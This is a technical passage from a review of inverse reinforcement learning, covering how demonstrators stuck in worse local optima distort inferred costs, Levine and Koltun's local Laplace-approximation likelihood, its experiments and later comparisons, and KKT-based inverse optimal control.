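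The defence works if the choice of side follows the model. On each trial, the person has to compare the current total costs of both sides, regardless of what happened on the previous trial. For a given difference in cost, the choice of side also has to be as random as the variation within a side. A person who meets these conditions and still takes the two routes equally often must have some reason that offsets the extra length, and the fitted penalty measures it correctly. The conditions are plausible for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers whom Ziebart and colleagues studied, since experienced drivers know many routes and have reason to compare them.

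They fail in the moving-obstacle task. When the obstacle is at the centre, both paths are equally long and the fitted penalty is the log odds. If random order gives an even split, the left-to-right sweep would lead a researcher to infer a penalty of about 2.5 on going left, and the right-to-left sweep a penalty of about 2.2 on going right. The people and the scene are the same in both cases, so no fixed cost of the current movement can explain both sets of choices.

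Getting the overall amount of randomness wrong is a much smaller problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if a demonstrator is twice as consistent as the model assumes, the inferred reward is twice as large, which does not affect which behaviour is best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, likewise report that the two standard models of noisy choice tolerate any error in the assumed level of randomness. This holds only if the error is the same everywhere. A person who moves as if length had a weight of 10 but chooses sides as if it had a weight of 4.6 has two levels of randomness, and rescaling the whole cost cannot reproduce both.

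### Options that the demonstrator never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the general form of this error. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the flashy wrapping catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

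They sorted such cases by how the set of options the robot assumes relates to the set the person chose from. A trapped demonstrator fits the class in which the robot's set contains all of the person's options and some others, and the best option is among those others. Here, the person's set is one basin and the robot's set is every trajectory.

Freedman and colleagues simulated paths through four small grid worlds in which the true cost penalised both time and contact with lava. They compared a robot given the person's actual options with one given the wrong set. In the class that matches trapping, the second robot scored 0.228 points lower on average, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 2 points. The median loss was zero, so in many cases the wrong inference did not change what the robot did. One case reproduces the sign reversal in the two-route example. The robot's set contained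 shorter paths that touched as much lava as the demonstrated path, so the robot inferred that the person preferred to take longer.

The average loss was far larger, at 2.059, when the person also had options that the robot's set left out. In the worst cases, the demonstration was the poorest option in the robot's set, and the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume a large set of options. This is reasonable when the person has considered the best option, but with a trapped demonstrator, a larger set adds trajectories that the person never considered, and each low-cost one shifts the inferred weights.

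Modelling unreliable demonstrators as noisy does not remove the error, even when they are known to be unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a choice between two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and many others always take the worse one. The method is given in advance how poor each demonstrator may be, and it assumes more randomness in the poor ones. With enough poor demonstrators, it still ranks the worse action higher, because even a very noisy choice counts as slight evidence for the chosen action, and the evidence adds up. Many trials in which the hand passes on the longer side have the same effect.

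### How errors in the human model carry into the cost

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred cost. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found both a discouraging and an encouraging answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the assumed ones, and cost error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

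Hong and colleagues' discouraging result holds for any task with continuous actions. However small the error in the model, there is a demonstrator for whom the squared error in the parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs a demonstrator who strongly favours a tiny interval around each recorded action. These intervals contain all of the data but are so narrow that the demonstrator's behaviour as a whole hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because they would have to favour exactly the recorded actions and not others just like them.

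The encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

A better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred cost if each action's probability is strongly log-concave in the parameters. This means that the logarithm of the probability, plotted against the parameters, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

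A trapped demonstrator does not meet this condition. Someone who goes right because they went right last time would do so whatever their length weight, so the logarithm of the probability of going right is a flat line. Partial trapping also breaks the condition. For the person who is stuck in 5% of trials, the probability of the long route levels off just above 5% as the length weight grows, and its logarithm curves upwards there. Hong and colleagues give an example in which a sensible policy violates the condition. In a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is the best move when a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

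Even where the condition holds, c can be so small that the bound allows large errors. For the model in the two-route example, the curvature is 0.09 × P(long) × P(short), which is 0.0225 at a length weight of zero but only 0.0041 at the true weight of 10. If the researcher allows weights between 0 and 10, the factor 2/c is about 490. For the person who is stuck in 5% of trials, the divergence from the model is only 0.02, yet the error in the weight is 2.5. Route choices give little information about the length weight when nearly all of them should go the same way, so a few unexplained exceptions strongly affect the estimate.

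In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred cost grew gradually with the error in the assumed model of the demonstrator. Some simulated demonstrators could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 point or go on past lava to a goal worth 3, a choice similar to the one between two basins. Demonstrators who were too short-sighted preferred the waypoint, and the inferred value of the goal became gradually less accurate as their short-sightedness increased. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The people often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the assumed model changed from a near-optimal player towards the imitation of these people.

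These results are encouraging for anyone who can improve the model of the demonstrator, but they come from favourable cases. No demonstrator repeated an earlier choice out of habit, and each experiment inferred only one parameter, so the error could not be misattributed to a second feature such as "passes on the left".

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that squared distance is a poor measure of error, because two costs can have nearly the same parameters and rank all behaviour in opposite ways. The two-route example has this problem near an even split. A length weight of 0.1 predicts the long route in 49.3% of trials and a weight of −0.1 predicts it in 50.7%, so a tiny change in the data determines whether people seem to like or dislike long paths. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that depends on how a cost ranks behaviour. They prove that, under this measure, an arbitrarily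 small change in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

This is a worst case over a very wide range of reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the range might avoid some of the problems. Researchers who study movement usually restrict it to a handful of features, so their results should be less fragile than the theorem implies, provided none of the features separates the two sides of the obstacle.

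Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also found evidence that a rough model of the right kind of error is much better than none. They simulated people with several known biases and inferred what those people wanted. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give a worse answer than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the noisy model. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. The study did not simulate habit, but its results suggest that a model of a trapped demonstrator may not need the exact strength of the habit to reduce the cost shift.

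## The local likelihood of Levine and Koltun, and its test

The inferred costs shift because the partition function includes paths that the demonstrator never considered. Levine and Koltun's local likelihood leaves those paths out.

### Deriving the formula

The method treats a movement as a list of actions, such as the torques at each joint at each instant. If the starting state is known and the same actions always have the same effect, the actions determine the whole trajectory. Let u be the demonstrated actions and d the number of values in the list. An arm with two joints and 100 time steps has d = 200. For a list that differs from u by a small change δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

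C(u + δ) ≈ C(u) + g′δ + ½ δ′Hδ.

Here g is the gradient, which contains the slope of the cost in each of the d directions, and H is the Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Both describe the cost at the demonstration. The prime turns a column into a row, so g′δ is a single number. Completing the square gives

C(u + δ) ≈ C(u) − ½ g′H⁻¹g + ½ (δ + H⁻¹g)′H(δ + H⁻¹g).

If H is positive definite, i.e. if the cost curves upwards in every direction, this is a bowl. Its bottom lies at δ = −H⁻¹g, where the cost is ½ g′H⁻¹g lower than at the demonstration. The exponential of minus a bowl is a Gaussian, whose integral has a known value:

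Z ≈ exp(−C(u) + ½ g′H⁻¹g) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det H.

When we substitute this into log P = −C(u) − log Z, the cost of the demonstration cancels. What remains is the local log-likelihood:

log L = −½ g′H⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π.

If the cost is quadratic throughout the valley, this equals log P(τ | B), the log probability of the movement given its basin. It does not include the probability of the basin itself, which caused the trouble in the two-route example.

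Levine and Koltun write the formula for rewards rather than costs, so their H has the opposite sign and the determinant needs a minus sign. Their final formula omits that minus sign, although the preceding line includes it. Park and Levine print the formula correctly in *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*.

Statisticians call this kind of replacement a Laplace approximation, and they normally expand around a peak of the distribution, where the gradient is zero. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) uses this usual form to predict future trajectories, with a weighted Gaussian at each of several peaks. Levine and Koltun use a single Gaussian and expand around the demonstration, wherever it lies. They therefore don't have to search for the bottom of the valley, but they have to guess where it is from the slope and curvature at one point.

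### What makes the likelihood high

½ g′H⁻¹g is the estimated excess cost of the demonstration over the best movement nearby. It is small when the weights put the demonstration close to a local minimum of the cost. The term ½ log det H is larger when the cost rises more steeply around that minimum, which makes the model concentrate its probability there. The last term doesn't depend on the weights.

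Suppose there are only two action values and that some choice of weights gives g = (0.4, 0) and the diagonal matrix H = diag(4, 1). The minimum of the quadratic approximation is 0.1 away from the demonstration, and the demonstration's excess cost is 0.02. The log-likelihood is −0.02 + 0.69 − 1.84, or about −1.16. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Gradient | Hessian | Distance to the bottom | −½ g′H⁻¹g | ½ log det H | log L |
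|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | diag(4, 1) | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.69 | −1.16 |
| (4, 0) | diag(4, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0.69 | −3.14 |
| (0.1, 0) | diag(1, 1) | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0 | −1.84 |
| (20, 0) | diag(200, 50) | 0.1 | −1 | 4.61 | 1.77 |

A steeper slope in the same valley puts the demonstration further from the bottom and lowers the likelihood. A shallower valley also lowers it, even though the demonstration is just as close to the bottom. The last case is the original cost multiplied by 50, and it has by far the highest likelihood. (The logarithm can be positive because L is a probability density.)

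### Why precise movements imply a large cost

The factor of 50 is the best one possible. If we multiply every weight by s, both g and H grow by that factor, and the part of log L that depends on s is

−(s/2) g′H⁻¹g + (d/2) log s.

Its maximum is at

s = d / (g′H⁻¹g),

which is 2/0.04 = 50 in the example. Under the original cost, the model expects movements to scatter around the bottom with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. The demonstration missed by only 0.1 in one direction and not at all in the other. Multiplying the cost by 50 reduces the expected scatter to about 0.07 and 0.14, which suits the demonstration much better.

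A nearly perfect demonstration therefore implies an almost noiseless demonstrator. If the demonstration lies exactly at the minimum, g is zero and there is no best scale, because the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. With several demonstrations, the best scale is the total number of action values divided by the total of g′H⁻¹g, so the ordinary scatter of human movement keeps it finite. A computer program that has optimised its path very thoroughly may show hardly any scatter, and the scale may then be very large.

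The scale causes no trouble if we compare only neighbouring paths. In the two-route example, however, multiplying the cost by 50 would raise the difference between the routes from 3 to 150, and a globally normalised model would then assign almost no probability to the route the person just took.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this relationship between precision and scale. They asked 12 people to push a robot arm that was carrying a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. For each push, they calculated the least effort that would have had the same effect on a given feature. They estimated the person's precision as the number of action dimensions divided by twice the excess effort. In a quadratic valley, twice the excess cost is g′H⁻¹g, so this is the same formula. The estimates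 were significantly higher when the feature was the one the person had meant to change. An inefficient push was therefore a sign that the person cared about something missing from the robot's list of features.

We cannot tell from the scale whether a person cares a lot or moves precisely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that identifying a person's precision requires a task whose reward is known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates precision this way, first asking people for feedback on a reward that the researchers have specified. For a trapped demonstrator, such a task would have to measure precision both in choosing a route and in moving along it, since the two can differ.

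### Fitting the weights

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, its gradient and Hessian are weighted sums too:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … and H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

A program needs to calculate each feature's gradient and Hessian at the demonstration only once, and can then recombine them whenever the weights change. Most earlier methods solved the whole control problem again after each change.

With h = H⁻¹g, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to one weight is

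∂ log L / ∂wₖ = −gₖ′h + ½ h′Hₖh + ½ tr(H⁻¹Hₖ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The right-hand side is again an expected feature minus an observed one, as in the globally normalised fit, but the expectation now runs only over the Gaussian that surrounds the estimated bottom of the valley. On the tabletop, the short path on the left has no part in this average, so it cannot push the weights.

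Like the globally normalised log-likelihood, log L is concave in the weights over the region where H is positive definite for every demonstration, because g′H⁻¹g is jointly convex in g and H, and log det H is concave. Any local maximum in that region is therefore the maximum over the whole region. The difficulties are computing H⁻¹g quickly and finding initial weights inside the region.

### Computing it in linear time

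Solving for H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of d, so doubling the duration of a movement multiplies the processing time by eight. Levine and Koltun linearise the dynamics, which reduces that factor to two. They assume that, near the demonstration, a small change in the state or action at one time step changes the next state by a fixed matrix times that change.

The calculation can then run backwards from the end of the movement. At each time step, it keeps a summary of how the remaining cost depends on the current state. Park and Levine set out one version in detail. From the summary, they obtain the slope qₜ and the curvature matrix Qₜ of the remaining cost with respect to the action at time t. Apart from a constant, and with the signs changed to suit costs, the log-probability of that action is

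−½ qₜ′Qₜ⁻¹qₜ + ½ log det Qₜ.

The sum over all time steps is log L. For an arm with seven joints, each Qₜ is a seven-by-seven matrix, no matter how long the movement lasts. Engineers use nearly the same backward pass, called the linear-quadratic regulator, to find optimal actions when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

Linearising the dynamics discards the part of the Hessian that comes from their curvature. Levine and Koltun found that two linearised versions and the full calculation gave similar results. They add that modern solvers can handle the full Hessian for movements of moderate length. On their project page, they have since corrected the indexing of a matrix in the linear-time derivation, which matters to anyone who programs the method from the paper.

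### When the demonstration is not in a valley

For many choices of weights, the cost curves downwards in at least one direction around the demonstration, and the integral that should approximate Z is infinite. If H is diag(4, −1), for example, its determinant is negative and has no real logarithm. The formula can also fail when the determinant is positive. If H is diag(−4, −1), the determinant is 4 and the formula gives a number, but it is meaningless and rises as the slope gets steeper.

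Good weights avoid such cases, but random starting weights often fail for at least one demonstration. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature whose gradient is zero at the demonstration and whose Hessian is the identity matrix. It acts like a spring that pulls every action back towards its demonstrated value. They double its weight until H is positive definite for every demonstration, and then begin the fit. For example, if H = diag(4, −1), a weight of 2 gives diag(6, 1).

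The spring is not part of the demonstrator's cost, so its weight has to return to zero by the end. Removing it too fast can make H almost singular and the calculation unstable. Levine and Koltun remove it gradually with the augmented Lagrangian method, which solves a series of fitting problems and adjusts the penalty on the spring's weight after each one. Whenever the weight has not fallen, they multiply one part of the penalty by ten. If no combination of the real features puts every demonstration in a valley, there is no valid solution without the spring. A weight that does not return to zero therefore suggests that the features are wrong or that the demonstrations are not locally optimal.

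### Is local optimality the weaker assumption?

Levine and Koltun interpret their approximation as assuming that the demonstrator improves its actions locally instead of planning globally. They call this assumption "strictly less restrictive than the assumption of global optimality". They are right about perfect demonstrators, at least when the cost is smooth and there are no hard constraints. Every global optimum is also a local one, and demonstrators trapped at a worse local optimum satisfy only the local condition.

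The maximum entropy model gives some probability even to a trajectory that ends up halfway between two local minima of the cost, but the local likelihood requires the demonstration to be close enough to a local minimum for a convex quadratic to approximate the cost.

A cost with two equal valleys shows how close the local approximation is. Let x be the sideways position at which a hand passes an obstacle centred at 0, and let the cost be (x² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1. If the hand passes at 0.9, the approximation puts the bottom of the valley at 1.02 and the excess cost at 0.041. The true values are 1 and 0.036. If the hand passes at 0.6, the curvature is almost zero, and the approximation puts the bottom at 5.4 and the excess cost at 3.7, nine times the true value of 0.41. At 0.5 the cost curves downwards, so the local likelihood does not exist, although such a movement is only moderately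 unlikely under the maximum entropy model.

So once demonstrators are noisy, neither assumption is a special case of the other. The local likelihood suits a demonstrator who acts precisely but near the wrong optimum, while the global one suits a demonstrator who compares all the optima but acts imprecisely. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, object to the local method because they think everyday driving rarely comes close enough to an optimum, particularly when the researcher doesn't know the right features in advance.

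Hard obstacles cause a different problem. Suppose the hand slides round the right of the obstacle, touching its edge. No permissible small change would shorten the path, but a change that cut through the obstacle would, so the gradient of path length is not zero. This slope would count as imprecision under the formula. One solution is to replace the edge with a smooth, steep penalty, which also meets Levine and Koltun's requirement that features be differentiable. Another is to use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at a local optimum when the slope of the cost is balanced by the constraints that the movement touches. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), these conditions are the standard tool of constrained inverse optimal control, which infers unknown constraints from demonstrations when the cost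 is known, so local optimality remains a working assumption there too.

### The navigation experiment

To test the method on trapped demonstrators, Levine and Koltun simulated a traveller taking continuous steps across a plane. The traveller wanted to reach a low-cost region in the centre (a "reward peak" in the paper), but four high-cost regions ("pits") surrounded it. Each step also had a cost proportional to the square of its size. The inference methods had 26 features: 25 Gaussian bumps, evenly spaced in a grid over the plane, and the squared step size.

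The researchers produced globally optimal demonstrations by searching a discretised version of the plane. They produced locally optimal ones by starting with random actions and improving them until they reached a local optimum, which might pass a high-cost region on the wrong side. They varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 64 and repeated each test eight times with new random starting points.

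To score each inferred cost, they found the globally optimal paths under it and under the true cost from 32 new starting points. The score was the difference between the true costs of the two paths, so it was zero if the inferred cost led to equally good behaviour. This is a demanding test for a local method, because the score depends on choosing the right valley and the demonstrations were sometimes in the wrong one. The arbitrary scale of the inferred cost does not affect the score.

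The local method produced the right behaviour from both kinds of demonstration. Maximum entropy learning did not produce it from the locally optimal ones, however many were provided. A third method, which learns the future cost from each state instead of the cost itself, had trouble generalising to parts of the plane the demonstrations did not cover.

The cost shift predicts the failure of maximum entropy learning, but discretisation error caused part of it, because Levine and Koltun ran that method on a grid of states and actions. The globally optimal demonstrations help to separate the two causes. The grid was the same for both kinds of demonstration, but Levine and Koltun report a failure to converge only for the locally optimal kind. The starting points varied at random, so the demonstrators did not all make the same detour. As the two-route example suggested, such variety can cancel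 a false preference for one side without removing the whole error.

Several features of the experiment favour the local method. The method assumes locally optimal demonstrators, and the simulated ones fitted this assumption because a local optimiser had produced their paths. They had no habits, and they did not jump back to a remembered solution as some of Ganesh and colleagues' participants did. The grid of bumps could represent the true cost well, so no missing feature distorted the fit. The training and test paths also crossed the same plane, so the inferred cost did not have to work with a new arrangement of obstacles.

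Levine and Koltun developed a second version of the method for cases where a weighted sum of the available features cannot express the true cost. It uses a Gaussian process, a flexible way of fitting smooth functions, to turn features into costs. In the navigation task, it needed more demonstrations than the linear version. It was the only method that succeeded in a separate test with a two-link arm, where the features gave only the position of the arm's end. The demonstrations in that test were globally optimal, so it provides no evidence about trapping. Further tests with up to eight links showed that the local method remained fast and accurate as the number of joints grew.

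### A test with human drivers

The paper's only human demonstrations came from a driving simulator, where people drove in one of three styles: cutting off other cars, keeping clear of them, or following closely behind them. Levine and Koltun fitted the Gaussian-process version to sixteen 13-second examples and compared paths that were optimal under the inferred cost with held-out human drives.

The paths resembled the human drives in most respects. For the aggressive style, the path averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour and the human 158.2, and the car spent 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, compared with 16.7 for the human. The match was worse for the tailgater, where the inferred cost produced an average speed of 97.5 instead of 115.3. Nobody knew the drivers' true costs or whether they had found the best way through the traffic. The test therefore shows that the method can imitate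 a driving style from continuous controls, but not that it corrects for trapping in people.

### How others have used the method

Park and Levine applied the local likelihood to a person running. They transferred the recorded joint angles to a simulated body with 29 degrees of freedom, far too many for a grid, and inferred weights on joint torques, posture, foot position and other features. Optimising the inferred cost produced a run with a speed and stride length similar to the person's. A simple hand-written cost, which covered only balance, forward speed and effort, produced an unstable, tumbling gait. Under the inferred cost, the simulated runner took a large recovery step after a hard sideways push.

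Park and Levine's results also make it less certain that the method recovers what the runner was minimising. They suggest that the inferred cost helped the optimiser avoid poor local optima. This is useful in a robot, but it relates to the optimiser's task rather than the runner's goals. One of their features measured how far the shoulders and elbows departed from the recorded movement at each instant, so part of the cost simply penalised departures from the demonstration.

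Researchers in autonomous driving also adopted the method. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, report that two earlier groups used it to infer drivers' rewards from real traffic by treating the other cars as moving obstacles with fixed paths. Muench and colleagues extended it to two people who react to each other and have different costs. Their version expands both costs around the observed trajectories, then works backwards in time to calculate a Gaussian distribution over each person's next action, allowing for the other's. In simulations, the inferred rewards differed significantly from those obtained by assuming that the two could communicate instantly. In robotics, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) again replaced the partition function with a Laplace approximation.

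### What has replaced it

In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel developed an alternative that estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories and represents the cost with a neural network, which removes the need to design features by hand. Later researchers have often used the 2012 method as a baseline.

Wu and colleagues compared Levine and Koltun's local method with their own sampling method on recordings of cars at roundabouts. For cars driving freely, the two methods predicted paths almost equally well, with mean errors of 0.23 metres for the local method and 0.21 for theirs. For cars merging into traffic, the errors were 0.14 and 0.066 metres. In free driving, the log-likelihoods of −662 and −239 differed much more than the path errors would suggest, possibly because the local method found roughly the right best path but incorrectly estimated how much worse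 the alternatives were. However, Wu and colleagues calculated these likelihoods over trajectories from their own sampler, which gave their method an advantage.

They also found that the local method took 60 to 90 minutes to train, compared with 5 or 6 for theirs, and that noisy data or badly chosen features could cause numerical problems with the Hessian.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy using two large sets of highway data. On the set with more interaction between cars, the local method's predictions four seconds ahead were off by 4.53 metres, hardly better than the 4.92 metres from assuming that each car keeps its present velocity. Their sampling method reduced the error to 1.86 metres. They attribute the local method's poor result to the Laplace approximation, which they consider too inaccurate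 for a complex cost. The best evidence for this is that a variant of their method, which used the same trajectory solver as the local method but no Laplace approximation, had an error of 1.87 metres. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they found the local method quick to train. It took about one minute per pass through the data, compared with three for sampling, so its slowness at the roundabouts may have been due to the implementation.

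*Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (2026) still describes probabilistic methods as strongly dependent on how well they approximate the space of trajectories, and as often needing extensive sampling around the demonstrations. The two driving comparisons did not test what the local likelihood was designed to do well. They measured how well each method predicted ordinary driving, without identifying any drivers who were stuck on a worse path, so a method could score better even if detours had distorted its inferred costs.

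## What local shape reveals about the cost and what it hides

Levine and Koltun's likelihood avoids the cost shift because it depends only on the slope and curvature of the cost at the demonstration. This also means it cannot rank the demonstrator's valley against the others. For some costs, we can work out that ranking from a single valley, but only if we already know the right formula for the cost.

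### A preference that leaves no trace

The feature "passes on the left" from the two-route example is constant near any demonstration, because a small change to a path cannot move it to the other side. Its gradient and Hessian there are therefore zero. If v is its weight, the whole cost has

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + v × 0 and H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + v × 0.

The local log-likelihood depends on the weights only through g and H, so it has the same value for every v. The same proof covers any feature that is constant within each basin, and it holds for any number of demonstrations, even if some pass on the left and others on the right.

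Yet which route is better depends on v. The route on the right costs 3 more than the one on the left because of its length, but the feature adds v to the cost of the left route, so the right route costs 3 − v more in total. Someone who goes right is therefore trapped in the worse local optimum if v = 0, but has found the best route by a margin of 7 if v = 10. With a separate constant for each basin, we could rank any number of basins in any order, so the same movements fit a demonstrator on the best route and one on the worst.

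Counting how often people take each route does not help, because the local likelihood does not use the counts. A globally normalised fit with a length weight of 10 gives a penalty of 7.6 on the left when people pass 99 times on the right and once on the left, and a penalty of 3 when they split evenly. The local likelihood is equally flat in v for both records.

A fitting program still has to return some value for v. If the search starts at zero, v stays there because the derivative is zero, and a penalty on large weights also leads to zero. Zero is correct for a person who goes right out of habit but wrong for one who dislikes the left. Leaving the feature out also assumes that v is zero. So when a local method gives the correct ranking for a trapped demonstrator, the result may come partly from this default rather than from the data.

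Levine and Koltun describe features with discontinuities as "poorly suited" to their method, which seems to rule out one that jumps from 0 to 1, but a smooth feature can also take one value for every path on the left of the obstacle and another for every path on the right. One example is the net angle that the hand sweeps around the obstacle's centre, added up step by step. If the start and the target lie on opposite sides of the obstacle, every path on the right sweeps 180 degrees anticlockwise and every path on the left sweeps 180 degrees clockwise, however much the hand wobbles. A person who found clockwise sweeps tiring would have a smooth cost, but the local likelihood could not detect the preference.

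### A slope that exposes another valley

The double valley from the last section becomes more informative with one extra term:

C(x) = a(x² − 1)² + bx.

As before, x is the sideways position at which the hand passes the obstacle. The first term gives two equally deep valleys, at −1 and 1, and the second makes positions further to the right cost more. With a = 5 and b = 1, the slope is 20x(x² − 1) + 1. It is zero at the bottom of the right valley, x = 0.974, where the cost is 0.99, and at the bottom of the left valley, x = −1.024, where the cost is −1.01. A demonstrator who rests at 0.974 is trapped in a valley whose lowest cost is about 2 higher than the other's.

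Without the second term, the demonstrator would rest at exactly 1, so the small displacement tells us about b. Setting the slope to zero and solving gives

b = 4a × x(1 − x²).

At x = 0.974 this makes b one fifth of a, so if we know that a is 5, then b is 1. The valleys differ in depth by about 2b, so we can infer that the left one is about 2 lower without any demonstrations from it.

A globally normalised fit gets the sign of b wrong. The fitted model's mean position must equal the observed mean. At b = 0 the model is symmetric, so its mean is zero, and raising b moves the mean to the left. All the demonstrations are on the right, so their mean is positive and the fitted b must be negative, whatever the value of a. For example, if the hand scatters within the right valley as the true cost predicts, its mean position is 0.91. With a held at 5, the fit then gives a b of about −1.6, which makes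 the right valley 3.2 lower than the left, although it is really 2 higher.

The local calculation is easy only when the demonstrator is very precise. This cost predicts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2, nearly eight times the displacement that b causes. The mean position would be 0.91 with b = 1 and 0.95 with b = 0, a difference that exceeds twice the standard error only after about 120 movements. About 6% of the movements would also pass so close to the obstacle that the cost curves downwards, where the local likelihood does not exist.

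A bigger difficulty is that the calculation depends on the formula assumed for the cost. If we replace bx with b|x|, the cost of moving away from the midline is the same in both directions. On the right, x and |x| are equal, so the slope, the curvature and the local likelihood don't change, but the two valleys are now equally deep. If we instead keep bx and add 5 to the cost at every position on the left, the right valley becomes the lower one by 3. We can use the position 0.974 to infer the cost on the left only if we assume that the same linear term, bx, applies there.

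In general, local methods recover global facts only through the assumed form of the cost. This helps explain why Levine and Koltun's method did so well in their navigation experiment. Each position on the plane had the same cost whichever path crossed it, and the features could represent that cost. The demonstrations gave the slope of this cost at many positions, and with a cost of this form, those slopes add up to differences in cost between positions. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that even their more flexible version relies on its features to generalise to regions the demonstrations did not cover.

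### Methods that use only the slope

Another large family of methods does not use curvature at all. They start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the last section introduced. Let m(τ) = 0 stand for everything the movement must satisfy exactly, such as the mechanics of the arm, the start and the target, and let o(τ) ≤ 0 mean that it stays out of the obstacles. At a local optimum, apart from some degenerate cases, there are numbers ν and λ, called multipliers, such that

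∇C(τ) + ν′∇m(τ) + λ′∇o(τ) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Each λ is at least zero, and it is exactly zero if the movement does not touch the corresponding obstacle. It measures how fast the cost would fall if the edge of the obstacle gave way.

The inverse KKT method inserts the recorded movement and looks for weights and multipliers that make the left-hand side as small as possible. It minimises the residual

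R = ‖Σ wₖ∇Φₖ(τ) + ν′∇m(τ) + λ′∇o(τ)‖².

All the unknowns enter linearly, so this is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly without planning any movements. R is also zero when all the weights and multipliers are zero, so the researcher has to rule out that solution by fixing one weight or the sum of the weights.

Pontryagin's minimum principle provides similar conditions in continuous time. It uses a costate, which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the present state changed slightly. One equation describes how the costate changes over time, and another requires that no small change of action lowers the combined present and future cost. Islam, Herrmann and Carrasco (2024), in *Solvability of the Inverse Optimal Control problem based on the minimum principle*, analysed two methods based on these conditions, one soft-constrained and one hard-constrained.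 Whether a trajectory contained enough information to recover the true weights depended on its starting state and on the system's dynamics. The dynamics without control mattered more for the hard-constrained method.

*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) applies the same idea to a fragment of a movement. The unknown costate at the end of the fragment represents everything that happens afterwards. The weights and this costate solve a linear equation, and the rank of its matrix shows whether the fragment determines the weights. Basin-constant features have zero gradient, so the equation multiplies their weight by zero and the matrix loses rank. A researcher can therefore use the rank to discover that the data do not determine the weight, but not to recover its value.

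### Saddle points and maxima

In the double valley, the slope is also zero at x = 0.05, the top of the barrier. A hand that passed there would have a residual of zero under the true cost, even though any small change would improve the movement.

If the movement touches no obstacle, changing the sign of every weight and multiplier leaves the residual R the same, so R cannot be used to tell whether the demonstrator is minimising the cost or maximising it. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives an example in which the learner knows neither the exact cost nor the position of a box that the demonstrator avoids. When the two weights in the cost could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the demonstrations also fitted someone who wanted the longest possible path and had no box to avoid, so the method could learn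 nothing about the box. A second version had 20 weights, but all of them had to be positive, and the method recovered the box completely.

In more than one dimension, a point can be a minimum in one direction and a maximum in another, which makes it a saddle point. *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives an example with the cost (x₁² − 1.5²)² + (x₂² − 1)². Three points satisfy the KKT conditions of its problem, but only two are local optima. At the third, (0, 1), the cost has second derivatives of −9 along x₁ and 8 along x₂.

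Curvature separates these cases. Where the slope is zero, *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a local minimum: there must be some α > 0 such that

z′Hz ≥ α‖z‖² for every direction z.

If z′Hz is at most −α‖z‖² for every direction z, the point is a local maximum. In the double valley, the second derivative is about 37 at the bottom of the right valley and about −20 at the top of the barrier. Under constraints, the test needs to cover only the directions they permit, but it must also include the constraints' own curvature.

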